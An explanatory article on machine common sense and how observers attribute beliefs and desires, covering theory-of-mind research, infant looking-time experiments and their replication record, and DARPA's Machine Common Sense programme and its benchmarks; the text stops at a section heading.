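# Machine Common Sense and Reasoning About Other Agents' Mental States

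## What is machine common sense, and what is it to attribute a belief or a desire?

Machine common sense is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to give computers the everyday understanding people rely on but rarely state. People know, for example, that a cup falls when you let go of it, that a wall blocks the way, and that someone who opens the fridge probably wants something to eat. Part of this understanding concerns other people. Someone who sees a stranger patting her pockets at a front door knows at once that she wants her keys and thinks she may have them on her. Psychologists call the ability to make such judgements theory of mind, and researchers have tried for decades to work out how children acquire it and how a machine might.

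The difficulty arises even in an everyday case. Ana keeps her mug in the cupboard, but her flatmate moves it to the drying rack while she is out. When Ana comes home and wants tea, she walks to the cupboard.

Suppose a robot has watched the kitchen all day and knows that a mug has been moved from the cupboard to the rack. It also knows that Ana wants the mug, but not that she thinks it is still in the cupboard. If the robot predicts that she will go to where the mug is, it will wrongly predict the rack, even though its map of the room is correct. Better cameras would not help, and an out-of-date map would have given the right answer only by luck. The robot needs a separate record of where Ana believes the mug is. Without one, it can also misread what she wants. If it sees her at the cupboard and assumes that she knows everything it knows, it will conclude that she wants something other than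 the mug, and it might hand her a plate in an attempt to help.

A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Ana believes that her mug is in the cupboard. A desire is what a person would like to be true, and Ana would like to have the mug in her hand. An intention is what a person has decided to do, and Ana intends to open the cupboard and take the mug out. Her belief is a false belief, meaning that it does not match the world, although it was true when she formed it. Explaining why she would go to the cupboard requires both the desire, which gives her a reason to get up, and the belief, which determines where she looks.

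### Common sense as a goal of AI

*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for DARPA, the US military research agency that later funded a programme on the subject, takes its working definition from Wikipedia: common sense is the basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things that nearly everyone shares and that one can expect of nearly everyone without debate. Gunning divides this unstated background into three parts. Intuitive physics is a general grasp of how the physical world works. Intuitive psychology is a basic grasp of people's motives and behaviour. The third part is the common facts that an average adult knows. Ana's kitchen involves all three: a mug stays on the rack until someone moves it, Ana goes where she thinks her mug is, and people drink tea from mugs. Such knowledge is hard to collect because nobody needs to state it. Gunning's example is the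 sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", which no listener takes to mean that the canyon was flying.

AI researchers pursued common sense almost from the start, beginning with logic. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language. It would count as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. In the paper's worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and from sixteen premises (the car is at home, one can walk around a home, one can drive around a county) the program should deduce that he must walk to the car and drive. The most ambitious project in this line, Cyc, was by 2018 a 35-year effort to write common sense down in one logical system. Gunning, writing in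 October 2018, before large language models came into wide use, calls Cyc impressive but judges that it never became a generally useful service, chiefly because it is brittle: its black-or-white definitions never quite match human concepts, questions in ordinary language never quite match its symbols, and someone has to tailor the system to each application. Other teams extracted knowledge from the web. NELL (Never Ending Language Learning) had been collecting facts from web pages around the clock since January 2010 and had reached 120 million of them, each with a confidence score. This approach scales far better than writing facts by hand, but Gunning found the results shallow, with ambiguities and inconsistencies that left little scope for reasoning beyond looking up an answer. In Gunning's diagnosis, both approaches lacked concepts grounded in perception and movement, of the kind a person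 uses when asked whether an elephant would fit through a doorway.

A different complaint is that all these projects collected knowledge without settling how to use it. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge in pursuing ordinary, practical goals. They compare the logical systems to calculators, in which the user enters axioms and gets a conclusion that matters only to the user. Someone who tells you to use common sense wants you to act differently. Brachman and Levesque think people mostly call on common sense when a routine breaks down, as when Ana finds the cupboard bare and checks the drying rack before she considers theft. Gunning's definition covers what people understand and theirs covers putting it to use, and a helper in the kitchen would need both.

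### Theory of mind

"Theory of mind", the best-known term in the modern study of intuitive psychology, comes from an experiment with a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) define an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They call this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. An individual need not be able to state the theory to have it.

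Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched four short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box, which in one version held heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the problem with the cement blocks.

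Premack and Woodruff favoured the reading that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also considered that she might only have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or that she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done. On this last reading, which they called empathy, she has an idea of the actor's purpose but no idea of what the actor knows. They described it as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", and they conceded that their first experiment could not decide between the readings. The actor in those tapes is not mistaken about where anything is, so an observer who ignores the actor's beliefs and attends only to the bananas would do just as well as one who considers them.

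Several commentators on the paper saw that the remedy was to give the actor a false belief. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the actor was not looking, or sneak a box away from behind a screen. Ana is in the same situation as this actor. When her belief is true, an observer can predict what she will do from the room alone. When her belief doesn't match the room, the observer's prediction shows which of them the observer used.

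### The Sally-Anne test

Developmental psychologists built this reasoning into a test for children. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the first version in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. Leslie (2000) points out that to answer correctly, the child has to consider Sally's desire for the chocolate as well as her belief about its location.

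Four-year-olds tend to answer "the basket". Younger children tend to answer "the box", and they are not guessing. Like the robot in the drying rack example, they name the object's real location. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that everywhere researchers have looked, children go from consistently naming the real location to consistently naming the place where the character left the object, typically during the preschool years.

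Bloom and German (2000) argue in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that failing the task does not show that a three-year-old has no idea that people have beliefs. The child has to follow two characters, work out what Sally could not have seen, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she should. Three-year-olds also fail similarly structured tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Moreover, children far too young to pass the false belief task already adjust to what people know. In a study by Daniela O'Neill that Bloom and German cite, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When they later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been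 absent when it was put there.

They recommend an asymmetric reading, in which a pass is informative but a failure need not be. That seems right for children and chimpanzees, whose failures have so many possible causes. But even a pass shows only that the answer came from something other than the object's present location, not what that something is.

### Wanting without believing

Goal attribution means treating an action as aimed at an outcome, without representing what the agent believes. An observer who sees Ana cross the kitchen and expects her to get a mug has attributed a goal. Belief attribution also represents what she takes to be true. This distinction has been important in research on animals. Thirty years after Sarah's videotapes, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and intentions, and what others see and know,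 but that there was no evidence yet that they understand false beliefs. They called this a perception–goal psychology, in contrast to the human belief–desire psychology.

Bennett doubted that an observer could attribute goals without also attributing beliefs. Actions show what someone wants only given some assumption about what they believe, and vice versa. An observer that assumes nothing about what Ana believes has no reason to connect her walk with a mug. The observer can get round this problem by assuming that everyone shares its own picture of the room. Attributing goals this way takes little computation and is usually right, but it fails when someone has missed something, which is the kind of case the Sally-Anne test uses.

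In an intermediate case, an observer might know that Ana was out when the mug moved, and so not expect her to go straight to the rack, but have no idea where she will go. To predict that she will go to the cupboard, the observer must also know that she thinks the mug is still there.

Children's progress suggests that understanding mental states also comes in several steps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe, who found it easiest to understand that two people can want different things. They next understood that people can believe different things, then that a person can be ignorant of something, then that a person can hold a false belief, and last that someone can hide a feeling. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differing beliefs, so the order is not fixed, but in both sequences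 differing desires come early and false belief comes late.

### Is attribution a way of predicting or a way of representing?

Philosophers disagree about what it is to attribute a belief. The most influential deflationary answer is Daniel Dennett's. His *True Believers* (1981) starts from different ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

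Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to an agent all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. Ana's experience includes putting the mug in the cupboard but not her flatmate moving it. The rule covers only true beliefs, and Dennett adds that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true ones. Ana's false belief that the mug is in the cupboard has such a history, because she correctly remembers where she put it and is right that it normally stays there.

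Dennett's next step is more controversial. He holds that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds "whatever its innards". Critics reply that this definition counts far too many things as believers. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and even a lectern could be said to want to stay where it is and believe it is already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy yields no prediction that we didn't have before. He is more lenient with the thermostat, but points out that its "belief" is about very little. If the same device were connected to a water tank, the same internal state would concern the water level. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would be much harder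 to find another setting in which it worked. A system therefore needs a sophisticated internal organisation to be predictable in this rich way, though not any particular one.

The opposing view holds that attribution depends on what goes on inside the observer. To attribute a belief to Ana, the observer must represent her as representing the kitchen in a certain way, which may be wrong. Psychologists call this metarepresentation. Perner, whose position Bloom and German outline, holds that children eventually learn that beliefs are mental representations and can misrepresent the world.

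Two robots might both predict that Ana will look for the mug in the cupboard, one because it keeps a separate record of how Ana thinks the kitchen is arranged, the other because it has a rule that people go back to where they left things. On the representational view, only the robot with the record has attributed a belief. Dennett's test is based on behaviour, and one correct prediction is not enough to pass it. If the flatmate then messages Ana about the mug, the robot with the record can update it and predict the rack. The robot with the rule will go wrong until someone writes it another rule, and it will need yet another for the case where Ana never reads the message. Bennett proposed settling such cases by complexity: an observer deserves credit for beliefs about beliefs when making the same predictions from behaviour alone would require dauntingly complex inference. Both camps can therefore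 agree to test the robots by varying the scene and checking how far their predictions hold up. For Dennett, success across a wide range of cases is what having the capacity to attribute beliefs consists in, whereas a representationalist treats it as evidence about the robot's inner workings, and inspecting those could still show that the robot lacks the capacity.

Some philosophers reject the choice between a full metarepresentational theory of mind and mere generalisation from behaviour. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, complains that most discussions allow an observer only these two options, which he calls "a false alternative". A third robot, between the two, might keep a list of where each person last saw each object. Such a list is more than a rule about behaviour, and it gives the right answer about Ana's mug. But it cannot represent Ana's mistake when she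 picks up her flatmate's identical mug and thinks it is her own.

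## What do infants understand about other people, and how secure is the evidence?

A ten-month-old cannot tell an experimenter where Sally will look when she comes back. Since the 1980s, psychologists have instead inferred what infants expected to happen from how long they look at an event. The results suggest that infants understand a good deal about other people years before they can pass the Sally-Anne test. Some engineers, most prominently in DARPA's programme, have adopted these results as targets for machines, so it matters which results other laboratories can reproduce.

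### Reading expectations from looking time

Psychologists study what infants expect using a method called violation of expectation. For example, an infant watches an animated ball jump over a wall to reach another ball. The experimenter repeats the scene, either a fixed number of times (familiarisation) or until the infant gets bored (habituation). A common criterion for boredom is that looking time over the last three trials has fallen to half that of the first three. Then the wall disappears and the infant sees two test events, in an order that varies between infants. In one, the ball rolls straight to the other ball. In the other, it makes the same jump as before, although the wall is gone. Each event continues until the infant looks away for a set time, typically two seconds. An observer, who ideally does not know which event is showing, times how long the infant looks.

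Infants generally look longer at things they have not seen before. They have just watched the jump until it bored them, so if they responded only to appearance, they should look longer at the straight path. If they look longer at the jump instead, psychologists conclude that they expected the ball to go straight once nothing stood in its way. This conclusion needs control conditions, because longer looking shows only that the infants could tell the two events apart and found one more interesting.

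### The main experiments

In 1998 Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as aimed at an object or at a place. Infants watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, as if they had seen the original reach as aimed at the toy rather than the place. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds did so more weakly. The pattern disappeared when a rod or a claw, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

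The experiment with the ball and the wall comes from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, a 1995 paper by György Gergely and colleagues, who took the phrase "the intentional stance" from Dennett. Their twelve-month-olds looked longer at the needless jump. A comparison group had seen the wall off to one side from the start, so the jump had never been necessary, and these infants looked about equally at both test events.

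Perhaps, though, infants have only learned that things that move by themselves tend to go in straight lines. Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke tested this in 2017 with 60 six-month-olds. They kept a barrier in the test events but made it lower, so both paths curved. The character either made a smaller jump that just cleared the barrier or repeated the old high jump. Infants looked longer at the high jump, even when the character had jumped needlessly in the first stage. Gergely's infants had shown no expectation in that situation.

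An observer who assumes that people don't waste effort can also infer how much someone wants something from how hard they will work for it. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Liu, Spelke and two colleagues tested this inference in 80 ten-month-olds. Infants saw a character jump a wall to reach one target but refuse to jump a wall of the same height to reach another. When the character could then choose freely between the two targets, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had been less willing to work for. Versions with steep ramps and wide gaps gave the same result.

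An infant could do all of this by assuming that everyone sees what it sees. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon ruled out that explanation in 2005 with 56 infants aged fifteen months. An actor hid a toy in a green box, and the toy later moved to a yellow one, sometimes while she watched and sometimes while she could not see it. She then reached into one of the boxes. When she had missed the move, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy really was. Fifteen-month-olds therefore appear to pass a nonverbal version of the Sally-Anne test more than two years before children can answer the spoken question.

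In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants also prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them. Infants watched a wooden climber with eyes struggle up a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters afterwards, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Because this experiment measured a choice, doubts about looking time do not apply to its main result.

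### Is looking time good evidence?

Critics of the looking-time experiments have two main worries. The samples may be so small that the effects could be noise, and infants may be responding to colour, brightness or motion, which psychologists mistake for an understanding of people. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) examined both worries using pooled data from 76 studies of objects and single agents, covering 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months.

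Infants looked at unexpected events about two seconds longer than at expected ones, or roughly a quarter longer. This is a small effect (0.29 standard deviations), but it was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies. Evidence on whether laboratories had left disappointing results unpublished was mixed. Two ways of correcting for this possible bias lowered the estimate to 0.23 and 0.17, both still reliably above zero. Even so, many individual infants will look longer at the expected event, so a statement such as "six-month-olds expect efficient action" describes the average of a group.

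Kunin and colleagues also tested the other worry, that infants were responding to visual novelty rather than to the violation itself. In every study in the pool, the expected test event looked different from the familiar scene but made sense, so extra looking at it measured the response to visual novelty. The difference in looking between the unexpected and expected events measured the response to the violation. If both were the same reaction to appearances, whatever strengthens one should strengthen the other. But infants who got bored faster reacted more strongly to new sights and no more strongly to violations. If novelty were driving the violation effect, the effect should also have been smaller in studies where the expected event was the newer-looking of the two, but it was not detectably smaller.

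This is good evidence that something besides visual novelty holds infants' attention, but it cannot establish what the infants in any one experiment were expecting. An infant who looks longer at the needless jump might be thinking about the ball's goal, or might have learned some regularity in how things move that no experiment has yet controlled for. The pool also omits several papers in which infants looked longer at the *expected* event, because those papers lacked the necessary figures. Liu, one of the four authors, had run a good share of the experiments, although the team registered its main analyses in advance and did not select studies by their results. The pool includes only infants up to twelve months old and covers only objects and single agents, so it offers no support for the work on false belief or helpers.

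### What happened when other laboratories tried

The best-supported findings are that infants attribute goals to agents and expect them to act efficiently. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) found both effects in two successive experiments. Eleven-month-olds watched plain shapes move around a grid on a screen at home, though the goal effect only just reached significance each time. The evidence for goal attribution is weaker when experimenters measure where infants look before an action finishes. In a 2019 multi-laboratory study, Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues found that infants looked ahead along the agent's previous path rather than towards its goal. Infants may be able to recognise that an action does not fit a goal but not use the goal to predict the action in time.

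The evidence that infants prefer helpers is much less secure. ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment with shared materials and pool the data. In ManyBabies4, 37 laboratories, with Hamlin on the team, repeated the hill experiment and analysed data from 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Among those who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49 per cent chose the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object pushed up or down the hill, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the project's report, concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

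The consortium's use of video instead of the live puppets of the 2007 experiment cannot easily explain all of the difference in results, because the consortium modelled its version on a video study that Hamlin had published in 2015 as a replication of the puppet show. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues had also pointed out that the climber in the puppet show bounced happily at the top of the hill, and found that infants preferred whichever character appeared alongside the bouncing. Infants may still be able to tell helping from hindering, since they could see the difference without having a favourite, but these findings mean that 26 choices out of 28 greatly overstated the preference.

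### Belief before the age of two

After Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, other teams using several methods reported signs of belief tracking in toddlers. Many used a camera to record where a child looked while waiting for a person to act, a measure called anticipatory looking. In the best-known of these studies, published in 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra found that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where an actor wrongly believed a ball to be.

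Zimmer (2025) describes later replication attempts in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, a dissertation that includes the full manuscript of a later ManyBabies study. Two laboratories, working with Southgate and Csibra, repeated the 2007 experiment with a larger sample and did not get the original result. A 2018 survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy covered 65 published and unpublished replication attempts with children and adults. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes, whichever method the researchers used. In several of the anticipatory-looking studies, many children did not look ahead even in the practice trials, where nobody had a false belief.

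The consortium therefore began with an easier question: whether people distinguish an agent who knows something from one who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. Participants watched an animation in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse runs through, hides in one box, and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear watches the mouse change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear has its back turned until the mouse has settled. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit the viewer watches.

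Adults behaved as predicted. They spent about 58 per cent of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56 per cent when the bear knew and 66 per cent when it did not. This difference was probably not noise. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than a rival, was 21 in favour of a difference between the conditions. For the simpler measure of where toddlers looked first, the Bayes factor was only 2.4, which is weak evidence.

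Schuwerk and colleagues call the toddlers' pattern puzzling and offer several explanations, all after the fact. The most plausible is based on eye movements. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults switched their gaze between mouse and bear about two and a half times on average, and more often when the bear was watching. Toddlers switched only about 1.3 times. They mostly followed the mouse, so they may not have noticed whether the bear was watching. Another explanation, which credits toddlers with far more understanding, is that they expected the mouse to give the bear a hint so that the game could go on. Because the same behaviour could reflect too little thinking about minds or a great deal of it, the measure cannot yet show what toddlers understand about knowledge.

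The experiment neither tested false belief nor repeated Onishi and Baillargeon's procedure. Anticipating an event may also be harder for toddlers than reacting to one, and a follow-up project is now measuring their reactions. Single laboratories also continue to report positive results. Central European University (CEU) summarises a study in which Bálint Varga and Ágnes Kovács showed infants a character who could climb one of two platforms, one with a view into two boxes and the other with a view into only one. Infants were surprised when the character chose the platform with the view into only one box.

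Even if the fifteen-month-olds' result is sound, it has more than one possible explanation. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed in 2005 that the infants might apply a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, like the rule-following robot in Ana's kitchen. Cecilia Heyes later argued that changes in what the infants saw and remembered could explain their looking, without any thought about the actor's mind. Others suspect that the belief tasks that replicate are those a child can solve by distinguishing people who know from people who don't. In some replications, children looked to the correct place when the agent had a true belief but were at chance when the belief was false. An observer would show this pattern if they realised that Ana missed the move but had no idea where she would go.

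### Inborn systems or experience?

Psychologists who accept the findings about goals and efficiency still disagree about where these expectations come from. In Spelke's theory of core knowledge, infants start with a few specialised systems, for objects, agents, places, number, geometry and social beings. Stojnić and colleagues summarise the system for agents as a single set of abstract concepts, in which agents cause things, have goals, pursue them efficiently and act on what they can perceive. Baillargeon credits infants with more, namely an intuitive grasp of mental states that guide people's actions. Woodward thinks infants gain these abilities one at a time, starting from what they learn by acting themselves.

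Woodward's best evidence comes from babies too young to pick things up. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, so that they could lift one with a swipe. Babies who had already played with the mittens looked longer when someone reached for a different toy, but babies who had not yet played with them did not. The failure of the rod and the claw to produce this effect in Woodward's earlier experiment also fits, since infants reach with hands. Gergely's animations are harder to explain by infants' own experience, because the agents are plain discs and infants have never jumped over a wall.

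Two experiments from Spelke's side suggest how both sides could be partly right. In 2013, Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Spelke used the mittens again, but let three-month-olds practise only with toys that had nothing in front of them. The babies then looked longer when someone made a needlessly roundabout reach, though their practice had taught them nothing about going around obstacles. In 2019, Liu and colleagues found the same result in three-month-olds with no mitten training, provided the reach visibly changed the object on contact. Experience seems to help babies recognise what a reach is for, while they seem to assume already that people pursue their goals efficiently. Neither experiment shows that this assumption is inborn, because the babies had already had three months to watch people.

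Age differences don't settle the question either. If infants built these abilities slowly from experience, we might expect violation effects to grow over the first year. Kunin and colleagues instead found smaller effects in studies of older infants, but they draw no strong conclusion from this because researchers tend to give older infants harder tests.

The dispute matters to engineers deciding whether to build these expectations into a machine or let it learn them. Baillargeon's position depends most on the false-belief findings. Spelke's and Woodward's would both remain tenable if those findings proved unreliable.

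### Which findings can serve as targets?

The two firmest results are that infants treat actions as aimed at objects and expect agents to reach their goals without wasting effort. Many laboratories have found both in infants aged six to twelve months, using several kinds of display, so a machine said to have infant-level common sense about people should reproduce them. Inferring value from effort is a reasonable third target, because it follows naturally from the expectation of efficiency and adults clearly do it. However, the evidence that ten-month-olds do it rests mainly on those 80 infants.

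The preference for helpers should come off the list of infant abilities, because several hundred babies failed to show it. *The Origins of Common Sense in Humans and Machines*, Smith, Kosoy and colleagues' abstract for a 2020 workshop on machine common sense, included telling helpers from hinderers among the things infants can do by their first birthday, which was a fair summary at the time. The babies' failure to show the preference also weakens the case for rewarding a machine for favouring helpers on the grounds that babies do.

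False belief needs different treatment, because a robot fetching Ana's mug has to handle her mistaken belief regardless of when children learn to handle such mistakes. The secure human benchmark is preschoolers' ability to say that Sally will look in the basket. The evidence from younger children is too unsettled to show that infants start out able to track beliefs, or that a machine should have this ability before it learns anything else.

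## What did DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme try to build, and how far did it get?

DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme aimed to give computers the common sense of a toddler and the everyday knowledge of an adult. DARPA called for proposals in October 2018 and planned four years of work from June 2019, though the end later slipped to 2024. David Gunning, who wrote the concept paper, started the programme, and Matthew Turek and then Howard Shrobe later led it. Language models passed most of the targets for adult knowledge within about two years. DARPA does not appear to have published a final score for the toddler half, which covered people's goals, their effort and what they can see.

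### Two routes to common sense

DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), describes two systems that other AI applications could use, for instance to check whether a planned action was reasonable or to work better with people. One system would learn from experience, as a child does, until it had the abilities of an 18-month-old. The other would read the web "like a research librarian" until it had the knowledge of an average American adult in 2018.

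DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Several teams would build the childlike models (Technical Area 1), one would build tests for them (Technical Area 2), and several more would build the web-reading system (Technical Area 3).

The teams working on childlike models had to include developmental psychologists as well as AI researchers. Teams could build knowledge into a model or have it learn from scratch, so DARPA did not have to choose between Spelke's core knowledge and Woodward's view that infants learn about action by acting. If a design decision depended on something psychologists didn't know, a team could propose its own experiments with infants. The models could acquire abilities in a different order from children, as long as they had them all by the end.

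The web teams could use any technique and did not need to include a psychologist. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, would test their systems. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, called common sense "the dark matter of artificial intelligence" in MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018). AI2 planned five sets of questions. Two asked what would happen next in an everyday scene, one in text and the other in images. The other three covered the most likely explanation for some observations, how to do things with ordinary objects, and how people behave and react. To prevent cheating, AI2 kept the final test questions hidden, showed each team only its score, and limited how often a team could try.

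### Three levels and a yearly target

For the childlike models, DARPA took milestones from infant research and asked for three levels of performance on them. For prediction, a model is given the kind of video that psychologists show to infants and outputs a measure of surprise, which testers compare with infants' looking behaviour. For experience learning, a video or simulation introduces an unfamiliar object, agent or place, and the model has to learn its properties. For problem solving, the model has to use its understanding to complete a task. A model tested on people's preferences, for example, might have to output high surprise when someone who always reaches for the ball reaches for the cup, then learn what a newcomer likes, and then fetch that object.

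| Year | Prediction | Experience learning | Problem solving | Web system: correct answers on every question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | – | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

Each percentage for the childlike models is the share of milestones on which the testers judged a model to match human performance. DARPA described these targets as the expected pace of progress and did not intend to cut a team's funding mainly for missing one. The year 4 targets for experience learning suggest DARPA expected learning about a new agent to be harder than learning about a new object.

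"Matching" an infant is a looser standard than it sounds. Infants' surprise is measured only as an average across a group, but a machine gives a surprise score for every clip, so someone has to decide how large or consistent those scores must be to count as a match.

### How much of this was about other minds?

The programme adopted the six domains of core knowledge but targeted only objects, agents and places. DARPA put theory of mind under the "social world", a domain the programme did not target. Theory of mind was not entirely excluded, because DARPA also described the agents domain as the source of its basic concepts, and a few milestones in that domain cover more than agents' goals.

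Gunning lists these milestones with the studies behind them. Most of the eleven milestones for agents concern matters such as having goals, acting efficiently and making an effort. Two come closer to belief: to "understand what agents can or cannot see", and to anticipate what people will do from the credibility of their "referential behavior", such as looking or pointing. For example, if someone has repeatedly looked excited about boxes that turned out to be empty, an infant should rely less on that person's gaze. Gunning bases this second milestone on a 2009 study by Diane Poulin-Dubois and Virginia Chow of how a looker's past reliability affects infants' reasoning about beliefs. No milestone explicitly requires a model to predict what someone with a false belief will do, and DARPA's reference list omits Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with the green and yellow boxes.

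A model could also have met the prediction target without handling either belief-related milestone. Gunning's list has about 25 milestones across the three domains, so the 80 per cent target required about 20. A model that handled objects, places and goals but could not track what anyone could see could have failed both belief-related milestones and about three others and still met the target.

Some of the social milestones had weak support. For the milestone about seeing, Gunning cites a 2013 study by Hamlin and colleagues on a different subject, whether infants like puppets that harm others with different tastes. He also cites Hamlin's work for two more milestones, on telling helpers from hinderers and learning whom to reach for, but the ManyBabies consortium later did not find that infants prefer helpers. DARPA did advise readers to imagine "error bars" around the ages in its chart and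 around its grouping of the abilities, but that caution does not cover the possibility that infants lack one of the abilities altogether.

The programme was mainly about objects, movement and goals, with a little about what people know. A separate DARPA programme, ASIST, studied the mental states of people working in teams.

### Testing machines as psychologists test infants

*IntPhys* (Riochet et al., 2018, later updated) presents the 2019 release of its benchmark as the programme's first evaluation. A system watches short clips of solid objects, with no people in them, and scores each one for plausibility. The clips test whether the system expects objects to continue existing when hidden, keep their shape and move along continuous paths.

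The programme's evaluators then built a much larger battery called PIAGET, short for Psychometric Intelligent Agent Graphical Environment and Testbed. Moore, Oakes and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. David Moore, Lisa Oakes and Koleen McCrink are developmental psychologists, and Victoria Romero works at CACI, the contractor whose engineers built the tests. They mainly objected that ordinary AI benchmarks produce a single leaderboard score, which doesn't show why a system fails.

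Their remedy was the factorial design, a standard tool in experimental psychology, in which the experimenter varies several features of a scene and tests every combination. In one PIAGET task, an object crosses a room. In the impossible version, it vanishes briefly and reappears where it would have been by then. Half the scenes also contain two screens, and in the impossible version of these, the object passes behind the first screen and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap between them. The task combines three kinds of movement with possible or impossible events, screens or no screens, and familiar or unfamiliar objects, which makes 24 kinds of scene. The evaluators produced fifty sets of 24, each with different walls, floors and screens, and kept everything else the same within a set. A system that does well only when there are no screens probably has trouble keeping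 track of hidden things. If unfamiliar objects are what lower its score, it has probably learned about particular objects and not about objects in general.

The evaluators also limited the practice material they gave the teams. A baby tested in a laboratory has months of experience of the world but has never seen the experiment. To approximate this, the evaluators supplied a program that generated practice scenes showing only possible events and omitting some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the test. Teams could also train on any other data, so the restriction made rehearsing for the test harder but not impossible.

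The evaluators also used control trials, scenes in which hardly anything happens, to measure how readily a system calls a scene plausible when there is nothing to judge. These mattered because every system tested on objects called possible scenes impossible more often than it called impossible scenes possible. A system that flagged every clip as impossible would catch all the violations without understanding any of them. On average, the systems did better on possible scenes when the object stayed in view, and better with straight movement than with an object thrown in an arc. Some handled unfamiliar objects better than others, but Moore and colleagues do not give scores for individual systems.

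By 2022 the battery had eight finished tasks, all based on surprise, a measure the evaluators used mainly for objects. They planned about forty tasks by the end of the programme, including some that require a system to move around a simulated room and find a reward it has seen disappear behind one of two identical screens. They had good reason to want both kinds, because a machine might detect that an event is odd without being able to use that knowledge. Young children show a similar gap. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle, yet two-year-olds asked to reach for a falling object reach for where it would have landed without the obstacle.

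Seven of the 22 concepts on the evaluators' full list concern agents. Other members of the evaluation effort took four of these, including goals and efficient action. Their Baby Intuitions Benchmark, together with a second benchmark called AGENT, is the programme's main test of how machines understand people. One of the concepts left to PIAGET is that "agents only know what they have seen / experienced". This is the closest concept in the battery to the Sally-Anne test, but a machine could satisfy it by separating people who know from people who don't, without representing a false belief.

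### Robots that walk, carry and grasp

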